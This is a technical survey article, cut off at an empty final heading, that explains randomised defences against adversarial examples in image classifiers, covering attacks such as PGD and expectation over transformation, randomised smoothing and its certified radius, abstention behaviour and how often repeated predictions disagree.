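# Randomised defences against adversarial examples and the consistency of their predictions

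## Adversarial examples, randomised defences and what consistency means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A randomised defence tries to counter such attacks by using fresh random numbers each time the model runs, for instance to add noise to an image or to pick one of several models. As a side effect, the same input can get different answers when it is submitted twice. Researchers disagree about whether this inconsistency is a nuisance, a source of protection or a needless risk.

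In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an early report on adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it, and that the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) show a typical case in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, where two photographs of a bagel look identical to a person but a classifier labels one of them "piano". Logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness. Theorists still study it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

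### Budgets, attackers and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a changed input x′ as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original x is at most ε, a budget that specifies how slight the change must be. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change every pixel by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance (square the change in each pixel, add up, take the root), so the attacker can concentrate the change in one pixel or spread it over many. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't have to stay within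 such budgets, but they argue for keeping them because a model that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model, its weights and the code of the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a score for every class or just the winning label. With a randomised defence, even a white-box attacker knows only the distribution of the random numbers, not the values the next run will draw. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as a white box that has partly become a black box.

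Carlini and colleagues consider a secret fair for a defender to keep if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper estimate, because a better attack may lower it. The usual white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which small pixel changes most increase the model's error, takes a small step in that direction, and brings the image back within the allowed limit on changes. Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *On the Limitations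 of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) counts only those the classifier got right before the attack, which gives a higher figure than counting the whole test set.

Randomness also makes the numerator hard to define. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, point out that a randomised classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, since it can classify the same input correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. Evaluators therefore have to choose a rule for counting successful attacks. Suppose a changed image fools a defence on 30% of runs. If an attack counts as successful only when all ten of ten runs are wrong, this one succeeds about six times in a million. If one wrong answer in ten runs is enough, it succeeds 97% of the time. Both rules are legitimate, so a robust accuracy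 figure for a randomised defence means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

### Attacking the average

PGD is less reliable against a randomised defence because it computes each gradient for one random draw, and the model uses a different draw on its next run. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws.

EOT began as an answer to a different question. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial objects that would keep working as the camera moved and the light changed. They optimised the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over a whole distribution of simulated viewpoints, and a standard classifier then labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and recognised a turtle in 2. A random viewpoint and a random defensive transformation are mathematically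 the same sort of thing, so the method carries over. Write t for a random transformation and f for the classifier. The attacker goes after the average output E[f(t(x))], using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

In practice the attacker draws t some number of times (ten or thirty, say), averages the resulting gradients, takes one step, and draws again.

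Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to published defences. One of these defences resized each image by a random amount and padded it randomly with zeros. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, even though an attack counted as a success only if all ten runs went wrong. The attacker did not have to guess the next random draw, because a change that worked on nearly all draws was enough.

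### Where the randomness goes

Randomised defences wrap an ordinary model, called the base classifier. A run is one complete prediction by the whole system, and it may take one pass through the base classifier or thousands.

The simplest randomised defences transform the input. Besides resizing and padding, defenders have tried random crops, random rotations and, in a defence called BaRT, a set of 25 transformations whose settings are also random.

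A second family of defences puts the noise inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons in each layer and scales up the rest. Other designs add Gaussian noise to the hidden layers, or replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution and sample from it. Li and colleagues note that in the designs that add Gaussian noise, a higher noise level σ (the standard deviation of the Gaussian) makes the network more robust but less accurate.

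The defender can also keep a pool of trained models and pick one at random for each input. A variant called MagNet randomises the filter instead of the classifier. It trains several auto-encoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) and sends each input through one chosen at random, in the hope that rebuilding the image removes the attacker's change.

Purification goes further in that direction. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model trained for that task. Ideally, this also removes the attacker's perturbation. The classifier receives only the cleaned image.

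The last family of defences takes a vote over many perturbed copies of the input. Region-based classification samples 10,000 points from a small cube around the input and returns the label that most of them receive. Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and runs the base classifier on each one. The vote share of a class is the probability that the base classifier returns it on a randomly perturbed copy, and p_A is the share of the top class. The smoothed classifier is the idealised system that always returns the class with the largest share. If that class has a large enough lead, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter its output. Nobody can compute the shares of a neural network exactly,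 so a real system estimates them from a finite number of copies and abstains, meaning it returns no label, when the count is too close.

New designs keep arriving. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for instance, targets black-box attackers who work from a model's scores.

### Three things called consistency

Repeat consistency means that a system gives the same answer when it runs again on the same input. People also call a system consistent when it gives the same answer to nearby inputs, which is robustness to small perturbations. A third meaning is that models with the same overall accuracy agree about individual inputs. When they disagree, this is called predictive multiplicity.

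A network can easily have one of these kinds of consistency without the others. An ordinary, undefended network labels the bagel photograph "bagel" every time, so its repeat consistency is perfect, but it labels a copy that no person could tell from the original "piano". A second network with the same architecture, trained from a different random starting point, may be just as accurate and repeatable as the first and still label some borderline photograph differently.

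The reverse case would be a randomised system that returns "bagel" with probability 55% and "piano" with probability 45%, both on the original photograph and on every image within the attacker's budget. An attacker gains nothing by perturbing the photograph, but a user who submits it twice will get conflicting answers about half the time. Agreement between models guarantees neither robustness to perturbations nor consistent answers to repeated queries. Szegedy and colleagues found that one perturbation can fool two separately trained networks, so models can fail together on a nearby input.

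A consistent prediction can still be wrong. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop rivals from copying a classifier by training on its outputs. The defence perturbs those outputs in a way that depends only on the input, so repeated queries return identical results, even where the perturbation has flipped an answer to the wrong class. The paper describes this as arguably preferable to nondeterministic answers. That may be true, but a user with one of the flipped inputs cannot discover the error by asking again.

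### How often two runs disagree

The disagreement rate is the probability that two independent runs on the same input give different answers. With two classes it takes one line to derive. Let p be the probability that a run returns class A. The runs disagree if the first returns A and the second returns B, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the order is reversed, which has the same probability. So the disagreement rate is

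2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so a system that gives its most common answer nine times in ten will give different answers on nearly one pair of runs in five. For p = 0.55 it is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so a system that returns the wrong class 90% of the time has the same 18%.

With more than two classes, the rate is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and it can exceed one half. For example, probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20% give a rate of 59.5%.

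In the formula, p is the probability that a whole run of the defence returns A. If the defence makes a single noisy pass through the base classifier, p is the vote share. If the defence takes a vote, p is the probability that A wins the vote, which is much closer to 0 or 1. At a vote share of 0.9, a majority vote among just eleven noisy copies reduces the disagreement rate from 18% to about 0.06%.

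A measure of consistency needs a rule for counting abstentions. Cohen and colleagues design their procedure so that each run returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α, which they usually set to 0.001. Two runs can return different classes only if at least one of them makes this error, so the probability that they differ in this way is at most 2α, or 0.2%. When the top two classes are nearly tied, it is far more common for one run to return a class and the next to abstain, which a user would probably also see as inconsistent.

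### Sampling error and split votes

Two different things can make a voting system contradict itself, and they call for different remedies.

One is sampling error. A finite vote only samples the base classifier's predictions, so a vote over few copies can pick the wrong class. At a vote share of 0.55, two runs of 101 copies each disagree about 26% of the time; with 1,001 copies the rate falls to roughly 0.15%. Cohen and colleagues' abstention figures show the same effect. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their procedure with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The photographs and the base classifier were the same throughout, so the drop comes only from using more copies.

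The other cause is a base classifier whose predictions really are split across noisy copies. If it says "bagel" on 55% of them, that share depends on the classifier, the noise level and the photograph, and drawing more copies only measures it more precisely. In a defence that makes one pass per run, two runs will disagree 49.5% of the time. A vote over many copies can hide the split, but the number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. Reducing the chance of a wrong winner to one in a thousand takes about 950 copies at a share of 55% and about 2.4 million at 50.1%. At an exact tie, no number of copies is enough. The defender can change the share itself only by altering the base classifier or the noise.

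Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could also craft a perturbation that leaves one class with barely more than half the votes and another with barely less. If the perturbation is just inside the radius where the smoothed classifier's answer provably holds, the idealised classifier still gives the same answer, but the real system, which works from a finite sample, will abstain at a high rate.

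There are three positions on how to handle this randomness. Those who follow Cohen and colleagues would average it away by voting over enough noisy copies of the input that the answer settles on the smoothed classifier's. Others would keep each prediction random because, in the words of a 2019 defence paper that Lucas and colleagues quote in order to dispute, randomness offers "a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent". Lucas and colleagues would run the defence with a fixed seed, reusing the same random numbers for every prediction, so that an attacker who resubmits an input gets the same answer each time.

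## Randomised smoothing and the case for averaging over noise

The smoothed classifier is deterministic. Except in exact ties, it always assigns an input the class that the base classifier is most likely to predict under Gaussian noise. Those who favour averaging regard this function as the actual defence and voting over noise samples as a way to estimate its output. In their view, a smoothed system can give different answers for the same input because of sampling error, just as two polls of the same electorate can differ. The remedy is to draw more samples, or to abstain when the vote is too close.

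They also argue that smoothing, unlike the defences EOT defeated, does not rely on the attacker being unable to guess the next random draw. Even an attacker who knows the base classifier and the noise level, and has unlimited computing power, cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer by moving an input less than its certified radius.

### From differential privacy to an exact radius

Voting over noisy copies began as a heuristic, and early versions such as region-based classification came without any proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (final version 2019). Differential privacy is a theory of how to add noise to a computation so that its output barely depends on any one person's data. Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to pixels, showing that if the noise hides any small change to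 the image, the class probabilities cannot change much. They called the method PixelDP and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with provable robustness. Bai Li and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, then used information theory to prove robustness within a larger radius for the same Gaussian noise.

Both guarantees were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the formula indicated. Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius, and the improvement is large in practice. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a PixelDP-style model with standard smoothing on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The two models have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy (81.1% and 81.6%). At a radius of 0.05, the older certificate guarantees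 a correct prediction on 51.7% of the test images, and the newer one on 75.8%. Some of the gap may come from the difference in noise, since the PixelDP-style model adds Laplace noise after its first layer and the other adds Gaussian noise to the image.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that, when Gaussian noise of level σ is added to an input x, the base classifier returns its top class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

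R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker could then change one pixel by about 163 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 16 each, and the smoothed classifier would still return A.

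The proof bounds the number of votes an attacker could take from A. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the points that voted for A are still likely to be sampled.

The defender knows only that the base classifier returns A on, say, 90% of the old cloud. In the worst case, the classifier's A region is where the new cloud is least likely to land. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two probability distributions apart, identifies that region. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, it is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst possible base classifier is linear.

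For a linear classifier the problem has only one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the old cloud, and the attacker moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. After the attack, A's vote share is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the centre by one standard deviation and leaves A with at least Φ(0.28), or 61% of the votes. With more classes, the same reasoning caps the runner-up's share at Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the distance at which the two bounds meet.

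No one can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the linear classifier in the proof changes its prediction just beyond R. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case, a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same class everywhere but whose certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

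The theorem also holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or size, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### PREDICT: answering or abstaining

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that use a sample of votes. PREDICT returns a class, and CERTIFY returns a class with a radius.

In PREDICT, the operator chooses a number of copies n and an error level α. The system adds fresh noise to each of n copies of the input, runs the base classifier on them, and counts the votes for the two most frequent classes, n_A and n_B. If the two classes were equally likely, these votes would split like n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin. A binomial test gives the probability (the p-value) that such tosses would split at least this unevenly in either direction. PREDICT returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, it returns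 the leading class for a split of 67 to 33 (p ≈ 0.0009) but abstains for a split of 66 to 34 (p ≈ 0.0018).

This rule returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α, so two runs contradict each other with probability at most 2α. The actual rate is usually far lower, because two runs can only contradict each other if both return an answer, and most runs abstain on close inputs. A user who repeats a query will therefore almost never get "bagel" and then "piano", but may well get "bagel" and then no answer.

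On ImageNet in 2019, using 10,000 copies instead of 100 cut abstentions from 12% to 1% but raised the time per prediction from 0.15 seconds to 15. The share of correct answers rose from 65% to 69%, and the share of wrong ones from 23% to 30%. So most of the images on which the classifier abstained with 100 copies were ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway. Cohen and colleagues correctly conclude that using 100 copies would lose little accuracy, but an operator who cares about getting the same prediction each time has a reason to use more.

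### CERTIFY: putting a number on stability

CERTIFY needs a trustworthy estimate of p_A as well as the winner's name. It works in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
2. Run it on a large batch of new copies (100,000) and count the votes for that guess.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
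4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, abstain.

The second batch has to be new. The class that wins a count has probably received slightly more than its true share of the votes, so estimating that share from the same votes would give too high a figure.

The lower bound in step 3 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n copies vote for the guessed class, the bound is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more has a probability of exactly α. Any smaller p_A would make a count that high less likely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

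Estimating the share of copies classified as A from a finite sample reduces the certified radius. Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and exactly 90% of the copies are classified as A. With 100 copies, the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.775, and the certified radius is 0.38 instead of 0.64. With 1,000 copies, the bound rises to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56, and with 100,000 they are 0.897 and 0.63. The radius also varies a little between runs because the count does, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 at 1,000 copies and below 0.003 at 100,000.

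Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), which limits the radius to about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. A system with σ = 0.5 therefore cannot certify a radius of 2 with 100,000 copies, however stable it is.

Two features of the procedure make it more conservative than necessary. First, to save effort, CERTIFY counts every vote not cast for A as a vote for a single rival class. If A has 60% and the runner-up only 10%, the theorem allows a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but CERTIFY would report at most 0.13. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they observed that the remaining votes typically do go to one class. Second, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is also conservative. Its optimal replacement is a randomised interval,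 which tightens the estimate by adding a little more randomness.

Certificates based on small samples can be considerably conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under actual attacks with certified accuracy from 200 noisy copies of each input. It finds gaps of up to 30 percentage points and attributes them partly to the Clopper–Pearson bound. However, the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget and the certificates an ℓ2 radius, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to sampling.

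Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, and Lin and colleagues say a tight bound still normally requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. More efficient sampling methods exist, but an operator can also avoid most of the computation by running PREDICT on live queries and CERTIFY only on a test set.

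### A borderline input

The value of abstaining is clearest when the vote is close. For an input with two plausible classes and a vote share of p_A = 0.55, a plain majority vote over 100 copies picks the wrong class about 13% of the time and ties in another 5%. PREDICT at α = 0.001 abstains unless one class gets at least 67 of the 100 votes, which happens in only about one run in 100 for this input. The table gives both rules at three sample sizes. The last column is the probability that one of two PREDICT runs returns a class and the other abstains.

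| Noisy copies | Plain vote picks the wrong class | PREDICT abstains | One PREDICT run answers, the other abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 99% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 56% | 49% |
| 10,000 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

At 100 copies PREDICT is very consistent on this input because it nearly always declines to answer. The chance that two runs return opposite classes is less than one in a million. At 1,000 copies, A needs 553 votes to be returned and gets 550 on average, so PREDICT answers about half the time, and a user who asks twice will see two different outcomes about half the time. At 10,000 copies it always answers A. On an input like this one, adding copies therefore makes the inconsistency that a user sees much worse before removing it.

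CERTIFY does worse on the same input. It picks the top class from the first 100 votes, so it starts with the wrong class at least 13% of the time. When it picks the wrong class, it almost always abstains, even with 100,000 copies in the second batch, because that class's true share is only 45%. When it does certify the right class, the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.06. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports the same pattern on whole test sets, where abstention rates tend to be higher for certification than for prediction. The paper's own models, trained on adversarial examples, abstain substantially less than the originals at every radius.

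*Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that hiding abstentions by always returning the leading class would overstate the certified guarantee, because an input that fails certification has no valid radius to report. Hiding them would also bring back the contradictions that a plain vote produces on close inputs.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

A larger σ scales up the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. In 2019, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers were right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Accuracy drops because the noise is so large. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on each of them has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example. The base classifier has to recognise the bagel despite this noise, so nearly everyone trains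 it on noisy images. Lin and colleagues find that certified accuracy falls sharply if the base classifier is trained only on clean ones.

Newer systems have surpassed those 2019 figures. The best recent ones first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model and then classify the result. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on images where the diffusion model had estimated the noise poorly. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. Standard accuracy is the same system's accuracy without any attack.

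| ℓ2 radius | Certified, 2019 | Standard, 2019 | Certified, 2025 | Standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 44% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

The improvement is well beyond sampling error, though the 2025 figures could each be off by several points because they come from only 100 images, compared with 500 for the 2019 figures. A good part of the gain comes from much better base models and denoisers, and the certification procedure is the same as in 2019.

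The trade-off remains even in the newer system, where doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduces standard accuracy from 79% to 68%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a steeper drop on ImageNet, from 74.4% to 56.0%, for a diffusion-based system without fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the same approach scored 86.6%, 73.5% and 48.0% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The 2019 classifiers had scored 77%, 66% and 47%, so six years of better models improved accuracy at the heaviest noise by only one percentage point. Image size probably explains much of the contrast with ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images can take more noise before their content disappears, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

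Sun and colleagues also show that the best noise level differs a lot from one image to the next. Their system uses one smoothed model to choose σ for each input and a second to classify it. The certificate is valid as long as the chosen σ is provably constant around the input. On CIFAR-10, using two models raises the certification time from about 14 to 23 seconds per image. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 but only 17.0% at radius 2.0, less than the 24.0% they got using σ = 1.0 for every image.

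Some certificates need neither noise nor sampling. The main way to get one is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. Such a network gives the same answer and the same radius on every run. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, with a standard accuracy of 41.0%. That was a clear advance for deterministic certificates, but smoothing had reached 37% at the same radius seven years earlier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) may help close the gap with a different approach. It computes a certificate directly from a formula, using the geometry of a pretrained model's internal representation, and reports competitive or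 better certified accuracy on ImageNet with little computation. For now, the practical reason to accept sampled votes is their accuracy at large radii.

High certified accuracy means that answers are correct, because researchers compute it on test images whose labels they know. A certificate on a single new input doesn't show that the answer is correct. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a useless classifier that returns one fixed class with a vote share of 0.75 on every input, and so receives a certificate every time. They also point out that adversarial examples can be certified. If an attacker pushes an image beyond its certified radius and well into another class's region, the wrong answer is provably stable. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside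 ordinary accuracy. Averaging determines which answer the system gives, but the quality of that answer still depends on the base classifier.

### Forcing a system to abstain

The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but not that PREDICT will identify it. An attacker can therefore force PREDICT to abstain with a perturbation inside that radius.

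In the worked example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, R = 0.64), the proof shows that a perturbation of length 0.58 could in the worst case reduce A's vote share from 90% to 55%. The smoothed classifier would still return A, as guaranteed. But the attacker would have produced the borderline input in the table above, on which the system abstains 99% of the time with 100 copies.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an abstention. A photo-sorting service can leave the picture unlabelled, but a system that has to act needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a simpler model. An attacker who can trigger abstentions at will can overload the fallback. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies this danger using a different attack, which plants a hidden trigger during training that later makes certification fail. Most of the load then moves to the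 fallback, which reduces either the system's correctness or its availability. The attack on PREDICT needs no access to training, but the attacker has to perturb each input separately.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy: certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear margin over every other class, instead of a bare lead. They do not work it out, but with two classes it follows directly from the bound in the proof. If the operator wants A's share to stay at or above some level m under any attack, the radius becomes

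R_m = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(m))

The right m depends on the number of copies. For PREDICT to answer at least 99% of the time at α = 0.001, m has to be about 77% with 100 copies, 59% with 1,000 and 53% with 10,000. In the worked example, these values reduce the radius from 0.64 to about 0.28, 0.53 and 0.61. With 100 copies, the answer is thus provably stable out to 0.64, but PREDICT reliably returns it only out to about 0.28. Using more copies closes most of this gap, but the computing time for every query rises proportionally.

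Published results mostly report the larger radius, computed with 10,000 or 100,000 copies, while operators of deployed services have good reason to use far fewer. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attacks. They found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that stop the attacks while preserving accuracy. An operator who tunes a system to resist the attacks it meets may therefore end up with weak certificates and have to rely on protection that the theorem does not guarantee.

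## The case for keeping single predictions random

Averaging gives the attacker a fixed target, and anyone with enough computing power can search it for weak points beyond the certified radius. If the defence makes a single random draw for each prediction, the attacker has to choose an input before the draw and cannot tailor it to the model that will classify it. Supporters of random predictions believe that this uncertainty protects the system and that averaging removes the protection.

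### One perturbation for many draws

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, made an early version of the argument for random resizing and padding. To see why their method worked, they limited the randomness to four outcomes by placing a 330 by 330 pixel image in one of the four corners of a 331 by 331 frame. Iterative attacks, which build up a perturbation in many small steps, could fool the network with the image in one position, but the perturbed image was much less likely to fool it in the others. The method needed no retraining and very little extra computation. Combined with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), it came second among the defences in a contest that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes.

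The padding experiment shows that a perturbation tailored to one draw transfers badly to another. It does not show whether some other perturbation would work on all four draws. Attacks using EOT later produced perturbations that worked on nearly every draw of the full defence.

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, designed BaRT, a random mix of individually weak transformations, to make such a perturbation impossible to find. They argued that an attacker cannot always find one perturbation that works against so many combinations, because one that works against one set of transformations will "hopefully" fail against another. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, even after allowing for the known problems with gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022)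 still described this type of defence as not rigorously evaluated.

### A game with no safe fixed move

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of this intuition. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for each input. The attacker's score is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong, minus a penalty. In the simpler version, the penalty is λ times the share of inputs altered, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and represents constraints on the attacker, such as a limited number of queries. An equilibrium would be a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

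If both sides must play deterministically, there is no equilibrium. Against a fixed classifier, the attacker's best move is to alter only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip on one side of the boundary with no true members of its class, so the defender does best to relabel the strip. Relabelling moves the boundary and exposes new inputs, which changes the attacker's best move. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because each round of training creates a new best attack. Their result depends on the penalty for altering inputs. Without it, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, and an uninteresting equilibrium can exist.

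The children's game of matching pennies has the same structure. One player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so anyone who plays predictably loses. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, illustrate it with two models that an attacker can fool separately but not together. For the bagel photograph, the possible outcomes would be these:

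| Attacker's choice | Defender draws model 1 | Defender draws model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation aimed at model 1 | "piano" | "bagel" |
| Perturbation aimed at model 2 | "bagel" | "piano" |

Suppose an attacker can fool either of two models, but no single perturbation fools both. Under attack, either model used alone is wrong every time, while a mixture that picks one of them with a fair coin is wrong only half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a mixture can gain only from cases like this. Its risk, meaning its expected error rate under the best attack, equals the average risk of its members minus a term that measures how often such cases occur.

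The gain therefore comes entirely from inputs on which the models' predictions differ. Both models classify the original photograph as "bagel", so a user who submits it twice gets the same answer. The disagreement rate on the attacked photograph is 50%, and an attacker who can resubmit it will soon get "piano". If the models gave the same answer on every attacked input, repeat consistency would be perfect, but the mixture would give no protection.

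Pinot and colleagues' second theorem is that a suitable mixture beats any deterministic classifier. The mixture uses a classifier h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best reply to the best attack on h₁. In a small illustrated example, the attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points, and adversarial training reduces this to 7. With an equal mixture, two of the original eight attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

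The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ, which limits the improvement it can guarantee. Adding h₂ makes new inputs vulnerable, and an attack on them succeeds with probability 1 − α. Because this is less than λ, the penalty for attacking, the attacker leaves them alone. But it follows from the best moves described above that the mixture's improvement on any input is also at most 1 − α. The guaranteed improvement is therefore always smaller than λ, and it shrinks to zero as λ does.

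Their experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. They trained one network adversarially and a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the mixture had a robust accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy without an attack was slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. For the attack, they computed the average over the two models exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

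### Why the averaged attack missed

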